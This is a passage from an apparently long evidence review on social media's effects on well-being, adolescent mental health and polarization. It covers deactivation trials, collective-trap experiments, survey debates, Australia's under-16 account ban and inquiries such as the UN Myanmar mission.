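The trials described so far kept people on a platform and changed what it showed them. Other researchers compare people who have access to a platform with people who don't. These comparisons measure the effect of the whole platform, so they can't show that the ranking caused any harm they find.

A small effect of access doesn't rule out a larger effect of ranking either, because parts of a platform can have opposite effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, whose toxicity filter worsened people's symptoms, suggest that a platform could harm users through unfavourable comparisons with others while relieving their loneliness. An access study would measure only the net effect.

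### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which a random group of Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 2,897 participants through advertisements shown to 1.9 million people. Those who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarized.

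Facebook seems to have both informed and divided people. But in the 2020 trials that kept people on Facebook, neither removing reshared posts nor switching to a chronological feed measurably reduced polarization. The 2018 fall in polarization among people who left Facebook may therefore have come from something other than the ranking, such as having more time for other things.

After the trial, people who had left Facebook still used it much less and placed a lower monetary value on it. They may have overestimated its value before, or lost the habit of using it.

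Two of the same economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, led a much larger trial in 2020 as part of the academic partnership with Meta. They designed it mainly to measure political outcomes, but *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on mood. The trial included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

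Staying off Facebook for the extra five weeks improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 61 outcomes the trial measured. Both changes are small, equivalent on each question to about 4 people in 100 moving one step up the scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Across a population, a shift of 0.06 standard deviations could still cut the share of people with poor mood from 10 percent to about 9.

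Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that leaving Facebook cut their time on its app by 37 minutes a day but their total time on apps by only 9. People who left Instagram spent all of the 20 minutes they freed up on other apps. So the trial mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with substitutes such as TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and web browsing. If several of these are about equally bad for mood, swapping one for another would show little benefit even though all of them do harm.

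### Did people feel better because they expected to?

Meta blamed participants' expectations for the result of its own deactivation test. Expectations are less of a problem in the 2020 trial, because everyone in it deactivated for at least a week and so knew the study was about quitting. But the treated group knew they had stayed away for longer, and they stood to earn $125 more, which might have improved some participants' moods.

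The spread of Facebook through American colleges in 2004 and 2005 provides a test without this weakness. Some colleges got Facebook before others, and in 2022 Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the staggered dates as a natural experiment. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. If distress rose by 3 points in the first group and by 2 points in the second, for example, the estimated effect of Facebook would be 1 point, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

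According to Allcott and colleagues, Facebook's arrival on college campuses worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40 percent more than the benefit of leaving Facebook in 2020. The students had not signed up for an experiment on quitting, so they had no reason to give the answers researchers hoped for. Whole campuses also got Facebook at about the same time, so the estimate includes the effects students had on one another, which a trial with scattered volunteers can't capture.

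However, Facebook had no News Feed at the time, so if the estimate is right, the platform harmed students before it had a ranked feed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin proposed that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which people can do from profiles and photographs alone. This is strong evidence that social media can do harm without engagement-based ranking. It doesn't show whether ranking later added to the harm, and because Facebook then had less than a hundredth of its later audience, the result may be a poor guide to the platform's effects today.

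### Using it more than intended

People who benefit from a platform may still use it more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this excess use. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which a person uses it more than she would have chosen in advance.

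In a 2020 study, about 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media use, so their measure also includes some reading, shopping and work.

To measure habit, researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

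To measure self-control, researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not immediately override it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept using the tool until the end of the experiment. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day. Someone who already uses her phone as much as she wants has little reason to limit herself, so the researchers treat these 22 minutes as use that people did not want.

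The long-run effect is larger because people who cut down this month will want the apps less next month, which makes it easier to cut down further. Using a model that combines habit with self-control problems, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31 percent reduction, if they had no self-control problems. The experiment measured the 22-minute reduction directly, while the 48-minute estimate also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to incentives. The researchers also helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

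Participants varied widely around this average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

These results partly support the two-selves model, in which an impulsive self keeps scrolling after the reflective self would have stopped. The model assumes that users foresee their own behaviour, and people in the comparison group underestimated their use over the following three weeks by only about 4 percent. Participants were worse at acting on what they knew. People told three weeks ahead that they would be paid to cut down correctly predicted that doing so would have lasting effects, and they could have made it easier by starting early. Yet they made only about 12 percent of the early reduction that the model predicts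 for people who fully take habit into account.

Cutting down improved overall well-being only slightly. The payments raised it by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The improvement came mainly from better concentration. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, depression or anxiety.

The 2026 brief estimates that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. Other estimates of a single platform's yearly value to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. On these figures, social media is worth much more to its users than overuse costs them. But the estimates of a platform's value usually rest on how much money people would demand to give it up while everyone else kept using it.

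### Quitting alone and quitting together

A student might pay to keep TikTok and still wish it didn't exist, because she would miss the jokes and plans her friends share there if she left alone, but not if everyone left. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured the difference between these two situations in an experiment with American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main sample had 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and several hundred people who did not use TikTok.

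The researchers first asked student users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. To encourage honest answers, they had a computer set the payment. A student received the computer's offer for deactivating if it was higher than the price she had named, and otherwise kept her account. Asking for more than she needed couldn't raise the payment, but it could make her miss an offer she would have accepted.

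TikTok users wanted $55 on average to quit alone, and Instagram users wanted $47. The averages fell to $39 and $37 when the researchers told them that all other participating students at their university would also get an offer to quit. Both platforms are therefore worth more to a user when more of her fellow students are on them.

Finally, the researchers asked students whether they would want to be paid to accept a four-week deactivation of all participating students' accounts, including their own, or would pay to bring it about. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users $6. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

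Bursztyn and colleagues write u(1, X) for a person's benefit from using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for her benefit from staying off it. The two questions then measure different things:

value of access = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Economists usually assume that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it, so a non-user's utility is the same whether other people use the product, u(0, X), or nobody does, u(0, 0). The students' answers imply a large gap between the two. In the table, the value when nobody uses the platform is set to zero, and the other values are calculated from the average answers.

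| Situation over four weeks | TikTok user | Instagram user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody uses the platform | $0 | $0 |
| She uses it and so does everyone else | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone else uses it and she does not | −$79 | −$53 |

The average TikTok user is $55 better off using the app than being the only one without it, so she keeps using it and would turn down $50 to stop. She would still be $24 better off if the app disappeared for everyone. Her continued use shows that she prefers using TikTok to being the only one without it, but not how either compares with nobody having it. She isn't making a mistake or lacking self-control, and she couldn't solve the problem by setting a time limit.

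This also weakens the argument that ranked feeds must give people something they value, since people keep coming back. A feed could bring people back by making it worse to miss a day, and Bursztyn and colleagues point out that producers have an incentive to make life worse for people who don't use their product. The experiment didn't vary the ranking or any other feature, though, so it can't show how much of the trap comes from the way these apps select posts, and a platform with a chronological feed could trap people too.

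### How far to trust the students' answers

A general dislike of technology doesn't explain why students paid to shut down TikTok for everyone. The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps to check whether students were acting on a dislike of big technology companies or a belief that other people spend too long on their phones. Students wanted to keep the navigation apps even when the choice applied to everyone.

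The collective choice was also rather hypothetical, because the researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited more than two-thirds of a university's students. Participants put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45 percent on average, which seems too high given that the recruiting company's panel included about 7 percent of undergraduates at these colleges. However, the students who thought it more likely were even keener for everyone to quit, so participants' doubts probably didn't create the result.

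Selection is a bigger problem, because people who love a platform are more likely to refuse to deactivate it for a study. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part in one such study. Among Instagram users, 39 percent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. The headline figures may therefore overstate how many students use a platform they wish didn't exist, but a substantial share still do.

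The answers about money also don't fit well with the answers to a direct question. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60 percent would pay for a four-week shutdown on campus. For Instagram, more users preferred a world without it (57 percent) than would pay for a shutdown (46 percent). Someone might enjoy a month's break from TikTok without wanting it gone for good. The evidence is good that many users are trapped, but it doesn't establish how many, or which app is worse.

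Users' own explanations support the proposed mechanism, at least for Instagram. Asked why they still used the platform, 76 percent of Instagram users and 40 percent of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. People who don't use a platform also bear some of the harm. Among the students who were not on TikTok, 83 percent would have paid to have others leave it.

A volunteer who quits Facebook in a deactivation trial still has friends there. If being left out makes her unhappy, the trial will underestimate how much better off she would be if everybody quit. But people who quit together might also move to another platform together. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared quitting TikTok alone with a proposed US ban that would remove everyone at once. People valued other social apps substantially more under a ban than if they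 quit alone. Closing one platform could therefore leave people feeling they have to use another because their friends do, and a student who would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok might benefit less than she expects.

### From adults to teenagers

Most of the public argument is about people younger than these participants. The 2020 deactivation trial and the phone experiment recruited only adults, and the main results of the trap experiment cover students aged 18 to 30. The closest evidence on teenage girls comes from the women aged 18 to 24 in the 2020 trial. Leaving Instagram improved their mood by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group defined by age and sex.

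This fits the worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the differences between the four groups were not quite statistically significant. On Facebook, the benefit was larger for people over 35 than for younger users. Young women had also probably heard more than anyone else that Instagram was bad for them, so their expectations could have contributed to their result.

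Some trials have asked young people to cut down on social media instead of quitting. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2023 trial by Helen Thai and colleagues, in which cutting down improved how young people with emotional distress felt about their appearance and weight. That outcome is close to the complaint in Instagram's internal research. But a trial of people who are already distressed can't show how cutting down affects an average teenager, and feeling better about one's weight doesn't necessarily mean recovering from depression.

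Combining trials should give a more reliable estimate than any single trial, but the result depends on which trials a reviewer includes. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier randomized experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated benefits ranged from 0.02 standard deviations in a trial with 151 people to 0.47 in one with 140. The average, weighted toward the more precise trials, was 0.11, about twice what they found in their own trial. Only two of the seven had published an analysis plan beforehand. Without one, researchers can more easily choose analyses that produce favorable results. Another 26 related experiments did not meet the criteria. A reviewer who included shorter breaks, or trials in which people only cut down, could reasonably get a different average. The trials also included too few teenagers, which averaging can't correct.

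Giving up social media could affect teenagers more or less than adults. A 14-year-old sees the same classmates every day, so being the only one without an app may hurt her more than it would hurt a 35-year-old. A trial in which she quit alone might find that she felt worse, even if her whole class would be happier without the app. She might also benefit more than an adult would, for instance by sleeping better. Randomly assigning whole schools to cut down together would come closer to answering the question parents are asking.

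Most research on social media and mood is not experimental. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own participants, the errors went in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign.

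## Surveys and population trends in adolescent mental health and polarization

Most of the evidence about teenagers comes from surveys that ask how long they spend on social media and how they feel, and from national statistics on depression and self-harm. Psychologists disagree about what these data show, even when they analyse the same survey.

### The case that social media caused the rise

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argue that adolescents' mental health got worse because their social lives moved onto smartphones in the early 2010s. Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) popularized the argument.

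The timing of the rise in adolescent depression is consistent with the claim that social media contributed to it. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 12 percent of girls aged 12 to 17 reported a major depressive episode in the past year in 2010, and about 23 percent did in 2019, before the pandemic. Among boys, the rate rose from about 4.5 percent to 9 percent. Haidt's book also reports that the rate of emergency-room visits for self-harm among American girls aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2010 and 2020. Girls account for most of the additional depression, but boys' rates rose by about the same proportion.

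The rise also appears outside the United States. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018, and loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 between 2012 and 2018.

Haidt and Twenge also point to a dose–response pattern, in which heavier users are worse off. In the UK Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around 2000, 14-year-olds who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. For girls, the ratio was 2.65. A 2022 analysis combining several studies found that the odds of depression rose by 13 percent with each extra hour a day. If each hour raises the odds by the same proportion, five hours would multiply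 them by 1.13⁵, or about 1.84.

Haidt and Rausch distinguish the claim that social media is unsafe for the adolescents who use it now from the claim that its spread caused much of the rise in mental illness after 2010. Public argument often merges the two. They consider the second claim harder to prove. They say they are arguing for the prosecution, and they ask readers to judge the first claim as a civil court would, by whether it is more likely true than not.

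The effects measured in trials are smaller than the second claim requires. If depression scores follow a bell curve, the rise among American girls from 12 to 23 percent means the average shifted by about 0.44 standard deviations. In the analysis that Haidt and Rausch prefer, cutting down on social media reduced depression by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, and in the 2020 trial, leaving Facebook improved mood by 0.06. Effects of that size would account for between about a seventh and a little under half of the rise.

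Haidt and Rausch respond that teenagers began to spend less time together in person, which affected even those without accounts, and that several years of heavy use during puberty may do more damage than a few weeks without social media can repair. Both points are reasonable, and an ordinary trial would miss the effects on teenagers without accounts. But the two points also mean that nobody has directly measured the extra harm needed to explain the trend.

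### One survey, two answers

The psychologists Amy Orben, now at Cambridge, and Andrew Przybylski, at Oxford, published the best-known reply in 2019, *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*. They ran thousands of defensible analyses on three large surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, and its association with well-being was only slightly more negative than that of regularly eating potatoes.

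One of their three surveys was the Millennium Cohort Study, the same survey in which heavy users had twice the rate of depression, but both results can be correct.

Part of the difference comes from how the results are presented. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so it makes weak relationships look even weaker. The table shows what several correlations would mean if 10 percent of all adolescents were depressed and both use and symptoms followed bell curves. The last three correlations come from a 2022 review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, as Haidt and Rausch report them.

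| Result | Correlation | Variation explained | Depressed, lightest-using quarter | Depressed, heaviest-using quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orben and Przybylski's upper limit | 0.06 | 0.4% | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| Hancock, all well-being measures | 0.01 | 0.01% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Hancock, depression | 0.13 | 1.7% | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| Hancock, anxiety | 0.18 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 14.3% |

The last row is based on the assumption that anxiety has the same 10 percent cutoff. A correlation that explains less than 2 percent of the variation can therefore correspond to nearly twice as much depression among heavy users. The same result can sound alarming or reassuring to parents, depending on whether a writer quotes the ratio or the share of variation explained.

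The rest of the difference comes from what each analysis includes. Orben and Przybylski counted television and games along with social media, analysed boys and girls together, and used broad measures of well-being. Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues reanalysed the same three surveys in 2022, looking only at social media and mental health among girls, and found much larger associations. Haidt and Rausch similarly object that Hancock's headline figure of 0.01 averages anxiety and depression with measures of social well-being. If girls who use Instagram more have both more friends and more anxiety, the average could show no relationship.

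Haidt and Twenge are right that an average over all screens, outcomes and adolescents is a poor test of a claim about depression in girls who use social media heavily. But Orben and Przybylski were testing the claim that screens in general were harming teenagers, which many people were making at the time. Narrower analyses also carry a risk, because a researcher who tries enough combinations of sex, app and symptom will find a large association somewhere. Haidt and Twenge at least give a reason for their combination, and the association reappears across several datasets.

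Most of these studies also ask adolescents to estimate their own use, which they do badly. Random errors would make a real relationship between use and mental health look weaker than it is. But if unhappy teenagers are more inclined to overestimate their use, the errors would exaggerate the relationship.

The dose–response pattern is also less regular than in the British figures. Twenge and two colleagues analysed 2022 PISA survey data from more than 270,000 students in 47 countries for a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026). Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were on average the most satisfied with their lives, ahead of girls who didn't use it at all. Among boys, satisfaction declined steadily with use only in Western Europe and English-speaking countries. Boys who used it for seven hours or more a day were more likely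 than light users to report very low satisfaction, but also more likely to give their lives 10 out of 10.

### Which came first

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024). She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She argued that evidence from studies following people over time suggested that young people who already had mental-health problems used social media more or differently. For example, a lonely 14-year-old may spend her evenings on TikTok because nobody has invited her out.

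Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cited don't show that the influence runs only from symptoms to social media use. They cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms, and two analyses of the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a long-running American project. In one analysis, increases in a child's use came before increases in depression. In the other, earlier symptoms did not predict later use. Odgers cites the same project as having found no drastic changes in brain development associated with digital technology.

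Some of the sceptics' own research supports part of Haidt's case. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, especially 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Haidt and Rausch cite this as a reason to set the minimum age at 16. The study also found the reverse relationship, with a drop in life satisfaction predicting more use a year later.

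Reverse causation seems to explain some of the correlation but not all of it. Even when heavier phone use comes before depression, though, it may not be the cause. If classmates start to bully a girl in September, she might be on her phone more by October and depressed by January. A yearly survey could pick up the phone use before the depression, even though the bullying caused both.

### Diagnoses, and countries without the trend

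Some of the rise in recorded mental illness among teenagers may come from changes in screening and recording. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie (2024), in *To What Extent are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?*, studied suicide-related hospital visits in New Jersey. They attributed much of the increase to official advice in 2011 to screen girls for depression every year and to new rules a few years later on how hospitals code suicidal thoughts. This weakens arguments based on hospital records. It affects household surveys less, because they ask teenagers about symptoms whether or not they have seen a doctor, although teenagers may have become more willing to report symptoms.

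Ferguson (2026) also objects in *The Kids Are All Right Online* that graphs starting around 2010 can cut off earlier rises and falls, and that mental health trends often turn without a known cause. A critic on a later expert panel pointed to official American data showing that adolescent wellness has improved and adolescent suicide has fallen in the last few years. If those improvements last while teenagers keep using social media as much as before, the simplest version of Haidt's account will be hard to defend.

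International comparisons are harder to reconcile with the claim that social media has harmed adolescent mental health. Odgers cites Matti Vuorre and Przybylski's analysis of 72 countries, which found no consistent association between well-being and the spread of social media. But the analysis tracked Facebook adoption among people of all ages, so it could easily miss harm to teenage girls. The World Happiness Report is more relevant because it looks at young people separately. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rank between 122nd and 133rd of 136 countries for the change in under-25s' happiness since 2006–2010. But youth well-being fell both in absolute terms and relative to adults only in those countries and Western Europe, even though young people elsewhere use social media just as much.

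This seems to contradict the PISA figures showing a decline almost everywhere, but the two comparisons cover different ages and years. The report's criterion is also fairly loose, since a region counts as an exception if its young people became happier or if their happiness held up better than that of people over 25.

The association also varies by place. According to Helliwell and colleagues, girls in Western Europe who use social media for more than seven hours a day score almost a full point lower on a 10-point scale of life satisfaction than girls who use it for less than an hour. Elsewhere the gap is about half as large for girls and essentially zero for boys. But the chapter on international evidence concludes that these differences can't account for the large falls in the West. Among British and Irish girls, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with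 a gain four times as large as moving from high to low social media use. Belonging might suffer when classmates are always on their phones, though, so the two explanations aren't entirely separate.

The comparison shows that heavy use alone is not enough to make a country's young people unhappy. Social media could still have harmed teenagers in rich Western countries in combination with something specific to those countries, such as how little time teenagers there spend with family.

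### Phones, the internet and the feed

Hardly any of these data concern ranking. A survey question about hours on social media doesn't distinguish an hour of messaging a best friend from an hour of watching recommended videos. Some of the harms that Haidt and Rausch stress, such as unwanted sexual advances, have little to do with the order of a feed. In an internal survey, 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving such advances within a week.

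The best population-level causal evidence concerns fast internet access, not social media alone. Haidt and Rausch describe studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that compared places that got broadband earlier with places that got it later. Young people's mental health got worse where broadband arrived, most of all among girls and young women. The one contrary study they found covers the United States from 2000 to 2008, before most teenagers had a smartphone, and attributes the improvement to a stronger local economy. These studies make it harder to dismiss the whole correlation as reverse causation, since teenagers' mental health doesn't affect when broadband reaches their town. But broadband also brings games, pornography and late-night entertainment, which could also contribute to the decline.

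Latin American data in the World Happiness Report come closest to separating ranked feeds from other kinds of social media. Use of platforms designed mainly for keeping in touch was clearly associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms driven by algorithmically selected content tended to be associated with less. Critics of ranking would predict this pattern, but WhatsApp and TikTok differ in much more than ranking, and people with close friends to write to are probably happier to begin with. The Happier Lives Institute (2026), which evaluates research on well-being, points out that most of the report's evidence is either correlational or about internet use more broadly.

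### What official reviews concluded

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General issued an advisory stating that there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children and adolescents, and called for stronger age limits. At the end of that year, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, reported that existing research did not justify blaming social media for changes in the health of adolescents as a whole. Mark Zuckerberg cited their report to the Senate in Meta's defence.

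These conclusions don't contradict each other. The Surgeon General asked whether anyone had shown the product to be safe, and the National Academies asked whether anyone had shown it to be harmful on a national scale. The evidence is too weak to show either.

The reviews also cited different papers. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared the sources of these two reports and of advisories from the American Psychological Association. Of 617 journal articles, only four, or less than 1 percent, appeared in all three. That percentage exaggerates the lack of overlap, because the Surgeon General cited just 64 articles and the overlap could not have exceeded about 10 percent. Still, four out of a possible 64 is very low. Members of the psychological association's panel had written about a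 fifth of the research it cited.

For *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media* (2025), Capraro, Globig and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to judge 26 claims from Haidt's book, to find out what they agreed on. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts rate and criticize written statements over several rounds until the wording satisfies nearly all of them. The table gives some of the results.

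| Final statement | Experts who rated it accurate or somewhat accurate |
| --- | --- |
| Adolescent mental health has declined in the United States over two decades | 99.2% |
| Heavy use of phones and social media can cause some sleep problems | 97.6% |
| Evidence that heavy use harms attention is not robust enough to confirm a causal link | 97.4% |
| Social media use is associated with body dissatisfaction among girls | 96.5% |
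| Evidence that heavy use causes behavioural addiction is preliminary and correlational | 92.2% |

Agreement was high partly because a statement becomes easier to accept as the panel adds qualifications to it. The experts' answers before deliberation are more informative. Two-thirds thought the overall effect depended on context, 26 percent thought it was moderately or strongly negative, and 4 percent thought it was positive. More than 56 percent believed that each of three policies, including a minimum age of 16 for social media, would generally help. After deliberation, more than 93 percent agreed that the evidence was too preliminary to support or challenge those policies.

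*New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, emphasized the experts' beliefs. A sceptic could quote the 93 percent from the same study. The panel was not a random sample of the field. Its members were recruited through nominations and personal networks, Haidt and Rausch helped draft the claims, and experts with more critical views were somewhat more likely to drop out. Two who stayed objected that the statement on addiction overlooked the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song.

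The reviews vary in quality. Mansfield (2025) selected the 25 reviews of the subject that had attracted the most attention online, but had to replace two because of concerns about research integrity.

### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025 Australia began to require ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The law could provide a test of what happens when young people quit social media together, on a scale that no researcher could arrange.

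So far, relatively few children have quit social media under Australia's ban. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 parent-child pairs before the law took effect and about 1,000 of them again three months later. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety, 2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a platform covered by the ban fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. According to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, Meta had counted 1.5 million affected accounts by the end of the first year.

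Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, but this provides almost no evidence on whether social media harms them. If losing an account improved a child's mood by 0.1 standard deviations and one child in ten lost an account, the average would improve by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 1,000 to detect. The survey also has no comparison group, and children might have felt different anyway, since the first round took place at the end of the Australian school year and the second near the start of the next.

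Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used a stronger design, regression discontinuity. Adolescents just under 16 are much like those just over 16, except that the law applies only to the younger ones, so a sudden jump in social media use at that birthday would show the law's effect. The researchers found no such jump among 408 adolescents, but they had designed the study to detect a gap of about 45 percentage points in daily use and could have missed a much smaller one. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. These changes may reflect some effect of the law, though the groups are small. More than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms.

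Ferguson's article is subtitled "Why Australia's social media ban wasn't necessary and didn't work". The early figures support the claim that the ban didn't work, at least in the first months. They can't support the claim that it wasn't necessary, because most children were still using social media, so the figures don't yet show what happens when children stop using it.

The most interesting early change is in what children believe about each other. The share who thought it quite or very true that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and the share who thought that those without it are missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. In Bursztyn and colleagues' study, fear of missing out kept many students on Instagram, so a law might reduce the pressure to use social media before most children leave the platforms. A drawback was that the share of parents who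 didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent.

eSafety plans further surveys up to late 2027, along with phone tracking and administrative records, and Barnes and colleagues planned to question their participants again in December 2026. If enforcement improves, the comparison at age 16 should give a good estimate of the law's effect on use. It will be less good for mental health. Someone who turned 16 last month has had only a month of legal access and still has younger friends, so the two sides of the birthday may look alike even if growing up without social media makes a large difference.

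The law exempts messaging services, so its effects could eventually provide some evidence about ranking. Children in the survey were already using these services more often. If most under-16s lost their accounts on feed-based platforms but kept their group chats, any change in their mental health would come from the platforms and not from phones in general, although it would still be impossible to separate the effect of ranking from that of the platforms' other features.

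### Political polarization over the decades

Trends in polarization fit a social media explanation less well than trends in adolescent depression do. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017), the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro combined eight measures of polarization from American election surveys. They found that polarization had grown most among older people, who were the least likely to use the internet and social media.

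This is good evidence against the idea that Americans became polarized mainly by scrolling through their own feeds, but weaker evidence against spillovers, which could also reach older people who never go online.

The same economists later compared 12 rich democracies in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*. In 1978 the average American partisan rated their own party about 27 points above the other on the feeling thermometer, and by 2020 the gap was about 56 points. This was the fastest growth of the 12; polarization rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, including Germany, Norway and Sweden. People in all 12 took up the internet and social media, so, as with young people's happiness, these can't by themselves explain why the trends differed. The American rise also began decades before Facebook existed. Social media might still increase polarization in a country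 with two hostile parties and partisan television.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (2023), by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, covers 496 studies. In established democracies, most relevant studies linked digital media to lower political trust, more populism and more polarization. The review also found links to greater political participation and knowledge, most clearly in autocracies and newer democracies. It mainly counts the direction of results, so it doesn't show how large the increase in polarization is, and only a small minority of the studies could identify causes. "Digital media" here includes online news, search engines and messaging as well as social networks, so the effect of ranking is as hard to isolate in this research as in the research on teenagers.

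## Official inquiries, verdicts and settlements as findings about harm

In March 2026, Meta lost two American jury trials decided on the civil standard of proof, which Haidt and Rausch ask their readers to use. Courts, unlike academics, can compel executives to testify under oath and companies to hand over documents. But a court or official inquiry answers only the questions set by law or by its mandate, and those are seldom about the order in which a feed shows posts.

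| Body | Question it had to answer | What it concluded about ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN mission on Myanmar, 2018 | Were there reasonable grounds to conclude that the army had committed grave crimes? | No specific finding; it criticized hate speech and slow moderation |
| London coroner, 2022 | How did Molly Russell die? | Algorithms had supplied some of the harmful posts |
| Los Angeles jury, March 2026 | Was negligence by Meta and YouTube a substantial factor in one woman's harm? | No separate finding |
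| New Mexico jury, March 2026 | Did Meta mislead users or take unfair advantage of them? | One item on a long list of alleged concealments |
| New Mexico judge, August 2026 | Had Meta created a public nuisance, and what should it do about it? | He left recommendations unchanged |
| European Commission, November 2026 (preliminary) | Did TikTok properly assess and reduce the risks of its feed? | The main subject |

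### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported a year later that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate and that the country's top generals should face investigation for genocide. The mission used a standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", that is lower than the one a criminal court needs for a conviction.

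The mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It described the company's response as slow and ineffective, based partly on its own experience. Its staff had four times reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly helping the mission, and each time Facebook replied that the post didn't break its rules.

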